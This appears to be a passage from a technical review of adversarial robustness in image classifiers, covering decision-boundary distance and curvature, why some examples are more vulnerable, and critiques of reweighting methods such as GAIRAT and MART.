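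In real images, low spatial frequencies make up the broad shapes and high frequencies the fine texture. Networks trained on MNIST and ImageNet had small margins, or distances to the decision boundary, at low frequencies and large margins at high frequencies. Training again on images with the high and low frequencies swapped roughly swapped the pattern of margins too, so the pattern came from the data and not just from the architecture.

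On CIFAR-10, the margins were fairly even across all frequencies, which suggested that the network used fine texture as well as shape. The researchers then trained a network on images filtered to keep only the lowest quarter of the frequency components. The boundary moved far away in the high-frequency directions, and test accuracy was 89.67%. Briefly retraining an ordinary network on filtered images had a similar effect. This is stronger evidence of a link between features and distance than the relabelling experiment, because the researchers removed a set of features and saw the boundary move in the matching directions.

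This result is also evidence against the dimpled manifold model. The filtered images do not vary in the high-frequency directions, so these directions lie off the manifold, and under the model the boundary should have been close to the images there. The experiment with inserted pixels found the opposite result, also in directions without any variation.

Neither paper explains the disagreement, but the layout of the data may be one reason. A first-layer weight that only ever multiplies an inserted zero gets no gradient from the training loss, so it can keep much of its random starting value and leave the network sensitive to that pixel. Convolutional networks slide small grids of weights across the image, and the same weights respond to both low and high frequencies, so training on low frequencies also affects the response to high ones. If this is right, directions in which the data doesn't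 vary make a network vulnerable only when it has separate weights for them.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that adversarial training on ImageNet increased margins most at high frequencies, where the boundary was already much farther away than the training perturbations could reach. They concluded that moving the training examples slightly in some directions can abruptly make a network insensitive to changes at right angles to them. Adversarial training may therefore discard information that no attack within the allowed perturbation size could have exploited, and so lose accuracy unnecessarily.

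Superposition could explain why many useful features are easy to attack together. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that overlap slightly. This works well as long as few features are active at once, because the interference between them stays small. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that an adversary can make all the interference point in the same direction.

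Suppose a target feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 others, and an adversary may change every feature by 0.05. Changing the target itself moves its reading by 0.05. Changing the other 100 in the directions that push the reading the same way adds 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5. The total shift is 0.55, eleven times what it would be without overlap.

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Making the features active less often increased the overlap between them and generally made the networks easier to attack, though the networks became less vulnerable when features formed opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the overlap, and in one comparison the ordinary network had twice the average interference of the adversarially trained one.

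The evidence from a full-size image network is less direct, because there is no known way to change the amount of superposition in one or measure it exactly. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders, which approximate a network's internal activity using a few active features at a time. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of adversarially trained networks more accurately than that of standard networks. Less superposition would explain this, but so would the loss of non-robust features, since a network with fewer features needs less overlap between them. The reduced overlap would then be a consequence of robust training rather than the reason it works.

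Superposition would explain the loss of accuracy, because a network that has to keep its features apart can represent fewer of them. If so, larger networks with enough data should lose less accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues' results do not test this cleanly, because their record-setting network was a different size from its predecessor and was also trained on a different number of images.

### Curved boundaries

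Alhussein Fawzi, Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and their co-authors studied the shape of the decision boundary. Curvature measures how sharply a surface bends, and for a sphere it is 1 divided by the radius. In their convention, a boundary has positive curvature in a direction if it bends around the input, like the inside of a bowl, and negative curvature if it bends away.

Where the decision boundary curves towards an input, a small perturbation can cross it in more directions. *Robustness of Classifiers to Universal Perturbations* (2018) argued that the boundaries around different images curve inwards along the same few directions. That would explain why a single perturbation can make a network misclassify most images. If so, flattening the boundary should make a network more robust.

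They tested a version of this in *Robustness via Curvature Regularization, and Vice Versa* (2019), though with the curvature of the training loss instead of the boundary. Suppose the loss increases with a slope of 1 at the original image, and the network makes an error once it has risen by 0.5. If the slope stays constant, the adversary has to move 0.5 units. If the slope itself increases at a rate of 100 per unit, moving about 0.09 units is enough. The regulariser adds a penalty for such changes in slope:

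penalty = ‖ gradient of the loss at (x + h·z) − gradient of the loss at x ‖².

Here z is a direction of length 1 given by the signs of the gradient, and h is a small step. On a flat loss surface the two gradients are the same, so the penalty is zero. Comparing two gradients avoids computing a full table of second derivatives, which would have 3,072 × 3,072 entries for a CIFAR-10 image.

Training with this penalty made networks much more robust without using adversarial examples. When Croce and Hein tested the CIFAR-10 model with AutoAttack in 2020, it had a standard accuracy of 83.11% and a robust accuracy of 38.50%. The Mądry model had higher standard and robust accuracy, although it was a larger network. So reducing curvature improves robustness, but this experiment provides no evidence that it avoids the loss of standard accuracy.

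It also leaves open whether the curvature of the boundary itself is responsible, because the loss and the boundary can have different shapes. For example, a linear classifier trained with the logistic loss has a curved loss surface but a flat boundary.

### Measuring the boundary around test images

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured the distance and curvature of the boundary directly in input space. They used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, that all their networks classified correctly. They mainly compared two ResNet-50s, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training at a Euclidean perturbation budget of 0.5.

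For each image, they searched for the smallest change δ that causes an error, by minimising

1 / (cross-entropy loss at x + δ) + κ · (length of δ),

where κ sets how strongly the search favours short changes. They then repeated the search with the added condition that the new change must be at right angles to all earlier ones, until they had 50 changes for each image. This gives a set of directions ordered from the nearest boundary point to more distant ones. The search does not guarantee the shortest possible changes, so all the distances are upper bounds.

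The accuracies they report along the first ten directions imply the following counts, out of 100 images.

| Distance (Euclidean) | Ordinary network: boundary within this distance, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th direction | Robust network, 1st direction | Robust, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
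| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

The ordinary network's boundary was within 0.25 of nearly every image in ten different directions. The distance grew slowly over all 50 directions, and even in the fiftieth, the changes needed to fool the network were hard to see. Adversarial training moved the boundary much farther from the images, and by the twentieth direction the changes for the robust network were visible. Two much larger networks, WideResNet-70-16 models with and without adversarial training, showed the same pattern. The training method affected the distances far more than the architecture did.

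The boundaries near an image must bend, in both the robust network and the ordinary one, because the search found 50 directions for every image. A linear classifier with ten classes has flat boundaries, and only nine of them separate the correct class from the others. Each search would use up one of these, leaving almost nothing to find after nine directions.

Paiton and colleagues also sampled 100 random combinations of the 50 directions for each image and looked for the boundary along each one. The distances mostly grew smoothly from one direction to another, with occasional gaps where the boundary was much farther away. If adversarial examples sat in isolated pockets, as Szegedy and colleagues suggested in 2013, the random combinations would usually miss them. The team rejects both that explanation and a later proposal that the boundary has sharp protrusions pointing at the images.

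Their argument is good but incomplete, because they left out boundary points that would need pixel values below 0 or above 1. For the ordinary network, this removed up to 60% of the sampled directions. The boundary is presumably far away in the missing directions, so the remaining ones make it look closer and more continuous than it is. Still, isolated pockets could hardly produce so many boundary points at such similar distances.

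Adversarial examples can take up little volume even when the boundary is close in many directions. Fifty directions are 1.6% of the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image, so a random perturbation has only about 1.6% of its squared length in them. Random noise can therefore be much larger than an adversarial change without changing the prediction. The measurements show that the boundary is close in many directions, but not what share of the space around an image the network misclassifies.

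The team measured curvature on 50 of the images, using ten directions for each. They trained versions of the networks with a smooth activation function, since the usual one has corners where curvature is undefined. They also derived the curvature formula and checked it on simple shapes, because earlier papers had used several conflicting formulas without deriving them.

At every point measured, the boundary bent inwards in some directions and outwards in others. It was more curved within the set of directions in which it lay close to the image than within a random set. Adversarial training flattened the boundary near the images and at points between pairs of test images with different labels. The check on larger networks gave similar results, but covered only ten images and eight directions.

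### Which accounts fit the measurements

The link between curvature and vulnerability still holds, as the less robust network had the more curved boundary. But the ordinary network's boundary had negative average curvature near the images, meaning that it bends away from them overall. This increases the distance to the boundary in neighbouring directions, so curvature alone cannot explain why the boundary is close. Paiton and colleagues did not test the claim that boundaries bend inwards along shared directions, because they chose directions separately for each image.

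The flattening of the boundary after adversarial training is evidence against the dimpled manifold model. If the training only deepened the dimples, the boundary should turn more sharply between examples of different classes. The team measured roughly there, between pairs of test images, and found the boundary flatter. This does not refute the model, because the wall of a dimple can be straight halfway up, but together with the experiment on filtered images it makes the model doubtful as a general account. The model's claim that networks can be steep in directions along which the data do not vary still holds for the inserted pixels.

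No one has properly tested boundary tilting in deep networks. A flat tilted boundary cannot explain why the boundary is close in 50 directions, and the relabelling experiment is evidence against overfitting as the main cause. A non-linear tilt towards low-variance directions is still possible. One could check this by measuring how much natural images vary along each of the 50 directions, but Paiton and colleagues leave the connection with overfitting to future work.

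The non-robust features explanation fits the measured distances well, because a network that uses many weak features, as in the Tsipras task, should be vulnerable in many directions. Superposition fits for a similar reason, and the measurements don't distinguish the two explanations. The feature explanation fits less well with how adversarial training changes which classes are nearby. If robust networks rely on features that people recognise, the classes nearest to an image of a cat should be other animals. In the ResNet-50, adversarial training instead spread the nearby classes more evenly for eight of the ten labels, which Paiton and colleagues read as a weaker link between closeness and meaning. The effect was smaller in the larger networks, where it appeared for six labels.

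The relabelling experiment and the filtered images are the best evidence that moving the boundary away from natural inputs reduces accuracy, because both show that some of the directions in which the boundary is close help to predict the label. Neither shows how many of these directions do, but repeating the relabelling experiment with perturbations along one of the 50 directions at a time would help to find out. If a new network trained on the perturbations along one direction learned nothing about ordinary images, a network could probably be made robust in that direction without losing accuracy.

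## Why some examples are more robust than others

The distance to the decision boundary varies widely between images. In Paiton and colleagues' robust ResNet-50, 28 of the 100 test images were non-robust at a budget of 0.5, while for 40 others the search found no boundary point within twice that distance. The network is the same for all of them, so some difference between the images must affect the distance. Different images may be vulnerable in another network.

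### Four properties that can come apart

An example can have a small margin, have a small logit margin, be hard to learn or be misclassified. These four properties tend to occur together, and researchers often treat them as one, but each can occur without the others.

An attack called DeepFool shows how the margin and the logit margin are related. It treats the network as linear around the current input, moves to the nearest boundary of that linear model, and repeats until the prediction changes. The Euclidean length of each step is

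(gap between the two classes' scores) / (length of the gap's gradient).

If the rival class has the second-highest score, the gap is the logit margin. Suppose one image has a gap of 10 and a gradient of length 50, and another has a gap of 2 and a gradient of length 2. The estimated distances are 0.2 and 1. With a budget of 0.5, the first image is non-robust and the second is robust, although the first has five times the logit margin. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (2017) argues that logit differences and adversarial error follow a universal pattern across models. Such a pattern could hold for whole datasets and still be little help in telling which of two images is closer to the boundary.

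Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019), in *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, compared confidence with distance to the decision boundary on the MNIST test set. Networks classified handwritten 1s with extremely high confidence, but a small change was enough to turn them into another digit. These images are easy to learn and correctly classified, yet they have small margins, probably because a 1 contains so little ink that a faint extra stroke makes a large difference. Confidence is a particularly poor guide on MNIST because most images, including mislabelled ones, get a probability of at least 0.999.

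Misclassified examples can also be far from the boundary. If a clear picture of a 9 is mislabeled as a 3, any good classifier will predict 9, which counts as an error even if the picture lies deep in the region for 9s.

### How distances change during training

Mickisch, Assion and colleagues used DeepFool to track the distance from images to the decision boundary while networks trained on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures (*Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, 2020). Before training, the boundary was very close to the images. The average distance jumped after the first epoch and then declined for the rest of ordinary training, even in late epochs when accuracy barely changed. Training images were no farther from the boundary than test images.

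Cross-entropy loss falls as logit margins rise, so training generally increases the logit margins on the training images. If the distances to the decision boundary shrink over the same epochs, the gradients must be growing faster than the logit margins.

Mickisch and colleagues reported the same decline on CIFAR-10 but left the results for a later version of the paper. Shamir and colleagues saw CIFAR-10 distances level off after the first few epochs, so distances may not always decline steadily.

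Replacing half of each training batch with PGD examples mostly stopped the decline in average distance. On Fashion-MNIST it fell only slightly after the first epoch, and on MNIST it rose a little. The Euclidean distance on MNIST ended nearly twice as large as after ordinary training.

Under both kinds of training, misclassified images were on average much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, and they kept getting closer. Mickisch and colleagues suggest that this happens because the loss penalises mistakes and so pulls the boundary towards them. When the boundary passes an image, the image becomes correctly classified, but its margin starts near zero. This would explain why examples that a network learns late often have small margins. It can't explain the whole decline in distance during ordinary training, because the boundary also seemed to get closer to images that were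 already correctly classified.

They doubt that overfitting is the cause, since the distances shrank while test error was still falling. They also reject limited network capacity as the cause, because the distances did not shrink when the same architecture was trained adversarially. That second argument works only if the adversarially trained network was equally accurate.

Later measurements on CIFAR-10 are less clear-cut. *Not So Robust After All* (Garaev, Rasheed and Khan, 2023) also used DeepFool, on two sizes of network.

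| Network | Training | Mean Euclidean distance | Mean maximum-norm distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 0.18 | 0.023 |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial, Euclidean | 0.66 | 0.082 |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial, maximum norm | 0.10 | 0.014 |
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 0.17 | 0.020 |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial, Euclidean | 1.37 | 0.162 |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial, maximum norm | 1.18 | 0.303 |

Adversarial training increased the mean distance in every case except the ResNet-18 with maximum-norm training, whose mean distance was smaller than both the ordinary network's and its own training budget. Yet its accuracy under a maximum-norm PGD attack was 57%, compared with 7% for the ordinary network. Garaev and colleagues conclude that DeepFool may be unreliable for measuring this distance. Alternatively, PGD may have missed many errors close to the images.

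The 0.303 in the last row also looks wrong. PGD with a budget of 0.25 reduced that network's accuracy to 5.2%, so nearly all its correctly classified images must have margins of 0.25 or less. The averages do show that adversarial training usually increases the distance to the boundary by a large factor, but they are unreliable for ranking individual images.

### The evidence for attackable and guarded points

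*Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* bases a training method on distance to the decision boundary, giving more weight to attackable examples. It claims that attackable points lie close to the boundary and guarded points lie far from it. This is true of any classifier by the definition of the margin, so the question is whether the paper's measurements capture distance.

Its measure, κ, is the number of PGD steps needed to make the network misclassify an example. The estimated distance is κ times the step size. For the three inputs of the earlier linear example, steps of 2/255, a budget of 8/255 and a maximum of ten steps give these values:

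| Input | True distance | κ | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct and robust | 0.10 | 10 | 0.078 |
| B, correct and non-robust | 0.02 | 3 | 0.024 |
| C, misclassified | 0.01, from the wrong side | 0 | 0 |

The estimate is reasonable for B. For A, PGD makes no progress after the fourth step, so κ equals its maximum of 10. A correctly classified input at a distance of 0.04 would get the same value. On a linear classifier, κ therefore sorts the non-robust examples into about four groups and puts all robust examples into one. On a deep network, PGD can change direction at the edge of the budget and succeed later, but the number of steps it takes there reflects the difficulty of the search more than distance.

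The paper supports its claim with plots of two toy datasets and of pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. For CIFAR-10, the team took a ResNet-18 after 30 epochs of adversarial training and sampled 1,000 training images from each class. They computed κ for each image and used principal component analysis to plot its ten logits in two dimensions. Images with a low κ mostly lay between the two classes, and images with a high κ lay farther out.

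These plots show each image's position in the network's output space, not in image space, and κ is computed from the same network. PGD succeeds when it changes the order of the logits, so an image whose logits are nearly tied will usually need fewer steps. The plots are therefore good evidence that κ is related to the logit margin in this network, but weak evidence about distance between images. A better test would be to compute κ in one network and compare it with the distances that a different attack finds in another.

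### Whether the difference belongs to the data

The same paper goes further and claims that data points are geometrically different regardless of the network. But its own training records show that the network matters to some extent. During adversarial training on CIFAR-10, many training images changed from attackable to guarded even though the data stayed the same. The number of guarded images kept rising, with a sudden jump when the learning rate fell at epoch 30. A weaker form of the claim could still hold, in which every network ranks the images in roughly the same order.

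Even this weaker form is not true in general. In Tsipras and colleagues' task, which has one strong feature and many weak ones of strength η, the ranking depends on the classifier. The table gives the typical maximum-norm distance to the boundary for the three classifiers compared earlier.

| Classifier | Strong feature right | Strong feature wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Weak average only | η | η |
| Strong feature with override | 3η/2 | η/2 |
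| Strong feature only | 1 | misclassified |

To fool the classifier in the middle row, an adversary has to move the weak average from η to −η/2 if the strong feature is right, but only to η/2 if it is wrong. The first classifier ignores the strong feature, so both groups are equally robust. A misleading strong feature, which is a property of the data, therefore makes an example less robust for some classifiers but not for others.

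Real networks trained on the same images may be similar enough to agree anyway. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, ranked CIFAR-10 training images by their loss under attack, averaged over training. An image's score is the share of images with a higher average loss, so the hardest image scores about 0 and the easiest about 1. They compared two rankings by averaging the difference between each image's two scores. Two unrelated rankings would differ by about 0.33 (the paper gives 0.375).

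A ResNet-18 and a much larger WideResNet-34 differed by only 0.03. Ranking images by how often the network misclassified them gave almost the same order as ranking them by loss, with a correlation of about 0.95. If the inputs are attacked, the misclassification ranking measures how much of training each image spent non-robust or misclassified. The result is therefore closer to a test of robustness than a ranking by loss would suggest.

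The architecture comparison is supposed to use PGD, but Liu and colleagues may have run it on unaltered images by mistake. Two runs of the same ResNet-18 differ by 0.019 in that comparison. In a separate comparison of attacks, the difference is 0.019 for unaltered images and 0.086 for PGD. Even a difference of 0.086 would mean that repeated runs largely agree, but if the architecture comparison did use unaltered images, the agreement between architectures under attack has not been measured.

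The rankings for unaltered and PGD-perturbed images differed by 0.17, about half the value for unrelated rankings. Some of this difference is variation between runs. The rest means that the images that are hard for an ordinary network only partly overlap with those that are hard under attack.

Raina and Gales (2023), in *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, examine whether the same samples are attackable on different models. They distinguish samples that are attackable on a single model from universally attackable samples, which are attackable on every model in a set. Fewer samples were universally attackable than were attackable on any individual model, so some were attackable on only part of the set. Raina and Gales also train detectors on known models to predict which samples will be attackable on an unseen one, which can work only if vulnerability is partly shared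 across models. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) applies the same approach to text classifiers.

The length of training can also change the ranking. In *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2018), 1 and 9 were the most vulnerable MNIST digits after ten epochs, but the pattern differed after one epoch and after thirty. Vulnerability therefore depends on both the data and the network. None of these studies compares the same images' distances to the decision boundary across several adversarially trained networks, which would show how much each contributes.

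### Distance and typicality

If small margins are partly due to the data, they should correlate with other signs that an example is unusual. Carlini and colleagues compared five measures of how typical an example is, on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

| Measure | An example counts as typical if |
|---|---|
| Distance | an attack needs a large change to alter its class |
| Retraining | the network's output for it changes little after further training on other data |
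| Agreement | separately trained networks give it similar outputs |
| Confidence | those networks give their predicted class a high probability |
| Privacy | networks classify it correctly even when training adds noise to hide individual examples |

The measures were strongly correlated overall. Distance correlated very closely with retraining on the three smaller datasets, and most closely with agreement and confidence on ImageNet.

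People's judgements were consistent with this. The team showed 400 people grids of nine images from one class and asked each person to pick either the best or the worst. On MNIST, a quarter of the images people picked as worst were among the 10% with the smallest distances, compared with 10% expected by chance.

Carlini and colleagues say that the measures give broadly the same results when the architecture changes. This is evidence for a shared ranking, but it is weakened by the fact that they had already rejected measures that depended too much on the model. One rejected measure was the order in which a network learns its training examples. This order differed between architectures, so how hard an image is to learn does not depend on the image alone.

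Some Fashion-MNIST "shirts" that look like dresses or shorts are exceptions to the correlation. Networks classify them with high confidence, but they rank in the lower half for distance, retraining and privacy. Carlini and colleagues call them memorised exceptions, because a network could hardly classify them so confidently without memorising them. These hard examples have a large logit margin but a comparatively small distance to the boundary.

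Another group consists of rare but unambiguous, well-drawn variants, such as 1s with serifs in MNIST. Networks trained with privacy noise fail on these images because the noise hides patterns that only a few examples share, though the images look typical by other measures.

### Differences between classes

Unusual examples are spread very unevenly across the classes. The shares below show how much of the least typical tenth of CIFAR-10's training images belongs to each class, calculated from the counts that Carlini and colleagues give for the retraining measure. If the classes were alike, each would have 10%.

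| Class | Share of the least typical tenth |
|---|---|
| Cat | 22% |
| Dog | 18% |
| Deer | 14% |
| Bird | 13% |
| Airplane | 7% |
| Horse | 7% |
| Ship | 6% |
| Truck | 5% |
| Frog | 4% |
| Automobile | 4% |

In Fashion-MNIST, four of the ten classes (shirts, T-shirts, pullovers and coats) make up 77% of the least typical tenth of examples. Trousers and sandals make up about 2% each. Retraining measures distance only indirectly, but its results are closely related to distance on these datasets.

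The ranking of classes by robustness is very different when the changes are random instead of adversarial. Song, Wang and Li (2019), in *Feedback Learning for Improving the Robustness of Neural Networks*, moved images in random directions until the prediction changed, and recorded the new class. On CIFAR-10 the new class was "bird" in 45% of searches, "frog" in 26% and "horse" in 0.02%. They call birds the most robust class and horses the most vulnerable, and suggest that robust classes occupy more of the input space.

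By the retraining measure, birds are less typical than average and horses are more typical. The two results are compatible because the methods measure different things. A long random search turns an image into something close to noise, so its result depends mainly on how the network classifies noisy pictures. A class can occupy a huge region of noisy pictures even if its real images are next to a boundary. The experiment by Song and colleagues shows that networks divide input space unequally among classes, but it doesn't show which class is easiest to attack.

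### Four candidate causes

An ambiguous image, one that could reasonably belong to either of two classes, should be near the boundary in any accurate network. The ranking by Liu and colleagues supports this, since many of the hardest CIFAR-10 and SVHN images are ambiguous or mislabelled, while the easiest images in each class look much alike. If an image is near the boundary because it is ambiguous, a larger margin would make the network confident about a class that can't be determined from the image.

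Rare examples may be less robust because the network has few similar training images to learn from. The close relation between an example's distance from the boundary and the retraining measure fits this explanation, but Carlini and colleagues offer a simpler reason for it. An attack moves the image towards the boundary and retraining moves the boundary, so both may measure the same distance. The 1s with serifs are another reason not to equate rare examples with vulnerable ones. Adding similar images to the training set would test the explanation directly, since this should increase the margin of a rare example but not of an ambiguous one.

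**Missing robust features.** An image may be clear to a person yet lack the robust features that a network has learned for its class. The network can then classify it correctly only by relying on non-robust features, as with the examples in the Tsipras task whose strong feature is misleading. In real data, good candidates are images that an ordinary network classifies correctly but a robust network gets wrong, such as those on which MixedNUTS gains standard accuracy. Training the network on more images of the same kind might help, but only if they contain a robust feature it can learn.

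An example with more neighbouring classes is more likely to have a small margin. If each neighbouring class had an independent 10% chance of coming within the budget, an image with one neighbour would be non-robust 10% of the time and an image with four neighbours 34% of the time. This fits the concentration of unusual examples among cats and dogs and among upper-body clothes. In the CIFAR-10 plots of *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, cats also overlap more with dogs than with ships.

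Crowding is hard to separate from ambiguity because similar classes also produce more images that people find unclear. Merging shirts, T-shirts, pullovers and coats into one class and retraining would help separate the two. Images that were vulnerable only because of the boundaries between these garments should become much more robust, while a shirt that looks like a dress should stay close to the boundary with the dress class.

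## Giving more weight to examples near the boundary

An attack within the perturbation budget can change a network's prediction only for images near the decision boundary, so a network with limited capacity might do best to concentrate on those. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* turns this idea into a training method called GAIRAT. The team found that large networks' error on attacked CIFAR-10 training images rose quickly with the budget. At 16/255, twice the usual budget, a ResNet-18 hardly reached zero error even on the unaltered training images. If the network cannot fit everything, the team reasons, it should use less of its capacity on images that are already safe from attack. Safe images become more common as training proceeds, and the team argues that they then outweigh the few attackable ones and cause robust overfitting.

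The training errors are better evidence that adversarial training needs so much capacity than the team's explanation of why it does. The team argues that the network has to smooth a volume around each image that is exponentially large in the number of input values. But a maximum-norm budget of 8/255 gives a cube with sides of 16/255, which in 3,072 dimensions fills only about one part in 10^3,694 of the input space.

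### How GAIRAT sets the weights

GAIRAT processes each batch of training images in four steps:

1. Run K steps of PGD on every image, usually ten. Before each step, check whether the network still classifies the current version correctly, and if so add one to the image's counter κ.
2. Turn κ into a weight between 0 and 1.
3. Divide each weight by the sum of the weights in the batch.
4. Multiply the loss on each attacked image by its weight, add up the results, and update the network.

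The usual formula for the second step is

weight = (1 + tanh(λ + 5 · (1 − 2κ/K))) / 2,

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. With K = 10 and λ = 0, the weight is almost 1 for κ = 0, exactly 0.5 for κ = 5 and about 0.00005 for κ = 10. The three inputs of the earlier linear example had κ values of 10, 3 and 0. If they made up a whole batch, GAIRAT would treat them as follows:

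| Input | κ | Weight | Share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct and robust | 10 | 0.00005 | 0.002% |
| B, correct and non-robust | 3 | 0.98 | 49.5% |
| C, misclassified | 0 | 1.00 | 50.5% |

Ordinary adversarial training would give each of the three images a third of the total weight. Here the weights fall so steeply as κ increases that one image with κ = 3 has more weight than 20,000 images with κ = 10 combined.

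The constant λ sets the value of κ at which the weight is 0.5, which is 4 when λ = −1. A very large λ makes every weight 1, which is ordinary adversarial training. In the team's tests, a smaller λ raised accuracy under PGD and lowered standard accuracy. The distances mean little before the network has learned to classify, so GAIRAT begins with equal weights, which it kept for the first 60 of 120 epochs in the main experiment.

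An image that the network misclassifies without any attack has κ = 0 and gets the largest weight, however far it is on the wrong side of the boundary. The team mentions that images far on the wrong side may be outliers and better discarded, but does not address them further. A mislabelled image therefore gets the largest weight for as long as the network predicts a different class from its label.

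The usual cross-entropy loss already gives more weight to difficult images. During training, an image pushes up its correct class's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives that class, so an image with p = 0.3 pushes 70 times as hard as one with p = 0.99. The team argues that this weighting is less useful in adversarial training because of what it calls the blocking effect. Adversarial training always uses the altered image with the highest loss it can find, so the network learns to prevent attacks from reaching high losses. The size of the loss then becomes a poorer guide to which images matter, and the team concludes that the weights have to be based on something else, for which it uses κ.

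### The reported gain and the attack that reversed it

On CIFAR-10, GAIRAT raised a WideResNet-32-10's accuracy under twenty-step PGD from 51.96% to 57.81%, while standard accuracy fell only from 86.92% to 85.75%. These are medians over five runs, each taken at the epoch with the best robust accuracy. Based on such results, the team conjectured that robustness and accuracy need not conflict.

The gain depended on the attack. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) retrained the GAIRAT model and multiplied its scores by 10 before computing the loss that PGD maximises. This scaling does not change the decision boundary or any prediction, but accuracy under attack was 43.89%, down from the 53.76% that the original paper reports for the end of training. The original paper also reports 46.08% for ordinary adversarial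 training under the stronger of its two attacks. Hitaj and colleagues tried other multipliers on an ordinary adversarially trained model, but none made the attack stronger than leaving the scores alone. GAIRAT was therefore less robust than ordinary adversarial training when each was attacked with the multiplier that worked best against it.

The difference was larger under AutoAttack. In *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with both methods. Against this attack, a WideResNet-32-10 reached 40.30% accuracy with GAIRAT and 48.46% with ordinary adversarial training. A ResNet-18 reached 33.35% and 44.90%, respectively.

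Longer PGD attacks did not reveal this. The GAIRAT team had tried up to 100 steps and found that accuracy levelled off, and Hitaj and colleagues note that even 200 very fine steps made little difference. The original paper did contain one clue. Adding GAIRAT's weights to TRADES raised accuracy by 6.9 points under twenty-step PGD, from 56.43% to 63.32%, but by only 2.4 points under a PGD attack with five random starts.

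### Why the weights can mislead an attack

Hitaj and colleagues attribute the false robustness to gradient masking, and suggest that larger scores restore a strong gradient. The gradient's strength can't be the whole explanation, because PGD uses only its sign. The rounding problem that Croce and Hein found doesn't explain the false robustness either, because they had to divide the scores, not multiply them, to make PGD work.

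A more likely explanation is that the gradient points in an unhelpful direction. For cross-entropy, the gradient is

the sum over wrong classes j of p_j · gradient of (score of class j − score of the correct class).

The attack therefore pushes towards all the wrong classes, in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose the correct class has a score of 1.0, its closest rival 0.8 and the other eight classes 0. Only 22% of the push is then towards the rival, and the rest is towards classes that are much harder to reach. Multiplying the scores by 10 raises the rival's share to more than 99%, so the attack moves towards the nearest boundary.

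GAIRAT's weights could easily produce such flat scores. An image that survives ten PGD steps gets almost no weight, so training does very little to widen the gap between the correct score and the others. The method also assumes that an image is far from the boundary if PGD fails to fool the network. If PGD fails because the image's gradients are misleading, the image still gets a high κ and nearly drops out of training, so the fault isn't corrected. Wang and colleagues show an image of this kind. Ordinary PGD stalled at about step 14 and had not fooled the network after 50 steps, while a version with momentum and a better choice of step size succeeded at step 15.

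In the published version of their paper, the GAIRAT team concede in reply that the method does not perform equally well against every attack. But they say nobody can expect training against one attack to protect against all of them, and they suggest including more attacks in training as future work. In an appendix, they report that robust accuracy falls to around 40% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which directly raises the highest wrong score relative to the correct one. They say robust accuracy also falls under this attack with ordinary adversarial training.

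That reply does not explain the difference between the methods. Ordinary adversarial training also uses only PGD, yet in tests by Wang and colleagues its accuracy on the WideResNet fell only from 49.43% under PGD to 48.46% under AutoAttack. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, their ResNet-18 with ordinary adversarial training kept 51.61% accuracy, whereas GAIRAT's accuracy was 39.86%.

The team also produced a variant that does hold up under AutoAttack. It uses 500,000 extra images, and its loss adds two terms for each image:

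w · (penalty on the PGD example) + (1 − w) · (penalty on the Carlini–Wagner example),

where w is GAIRAT's weight. With a WideResNet-28-10 it reached 59.64% under AutoAttack, against 59.53% for the same method without the weights. But the two weights in this formula always add up to 1, so a safe image counts as much as an attackable one. The weight now decides which attack the network trains on, and no longer directs capacity towards the boundary. The result is therefore no evidence for the original idea, even apart from the gain being only 0.11 points.

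### Weighting by confidence: MART

MART (misclassification-aware adversarial training) is slightly older than GAIRAT and uses a gentler weight. *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes the experiment behind it. A network trained with ten-step PGD classified 87% of its training images correctly. The researchers then trained again without perturbing the 13% it had misclassified, and robustness dropped sharply. It barely changed when they instead left an equally large sample of correctly classified images unperturbed.

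MART therefore puts more emphasis on images that the network gets wrong or is unsure about. With x for the original image, x′ for the attacked one and y for the correct class, its loss is

−log p_y(x′) − log(1 − highest wrong probability at x′) + 6 · (1 − p_y(x)) · KL(p(x), p(x′)).

The first part of the loss is cross-entropy plus a term that pushes down the strongest wrong class. The second is the divergence penalty from TRADES, with a weight for each image. *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) gives the coefficient as 6, following the original paper. The penalty is multiplied by 0.3 if the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.95, and by 4.8 if the probability is 0.2. The ratio between these multipliers is 16, compared with more than 20,000 in GAIRAT. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020), the paper on friendly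 adversarial training, points out that the second part is large for misclassified images and small for the others.

MART weights each example by the model's confidence on the unaltered image, which does not measure distance to the boundary. The handwritten 1s that Carlini and colleagues studied would get hardly any weight, despite their small margins.

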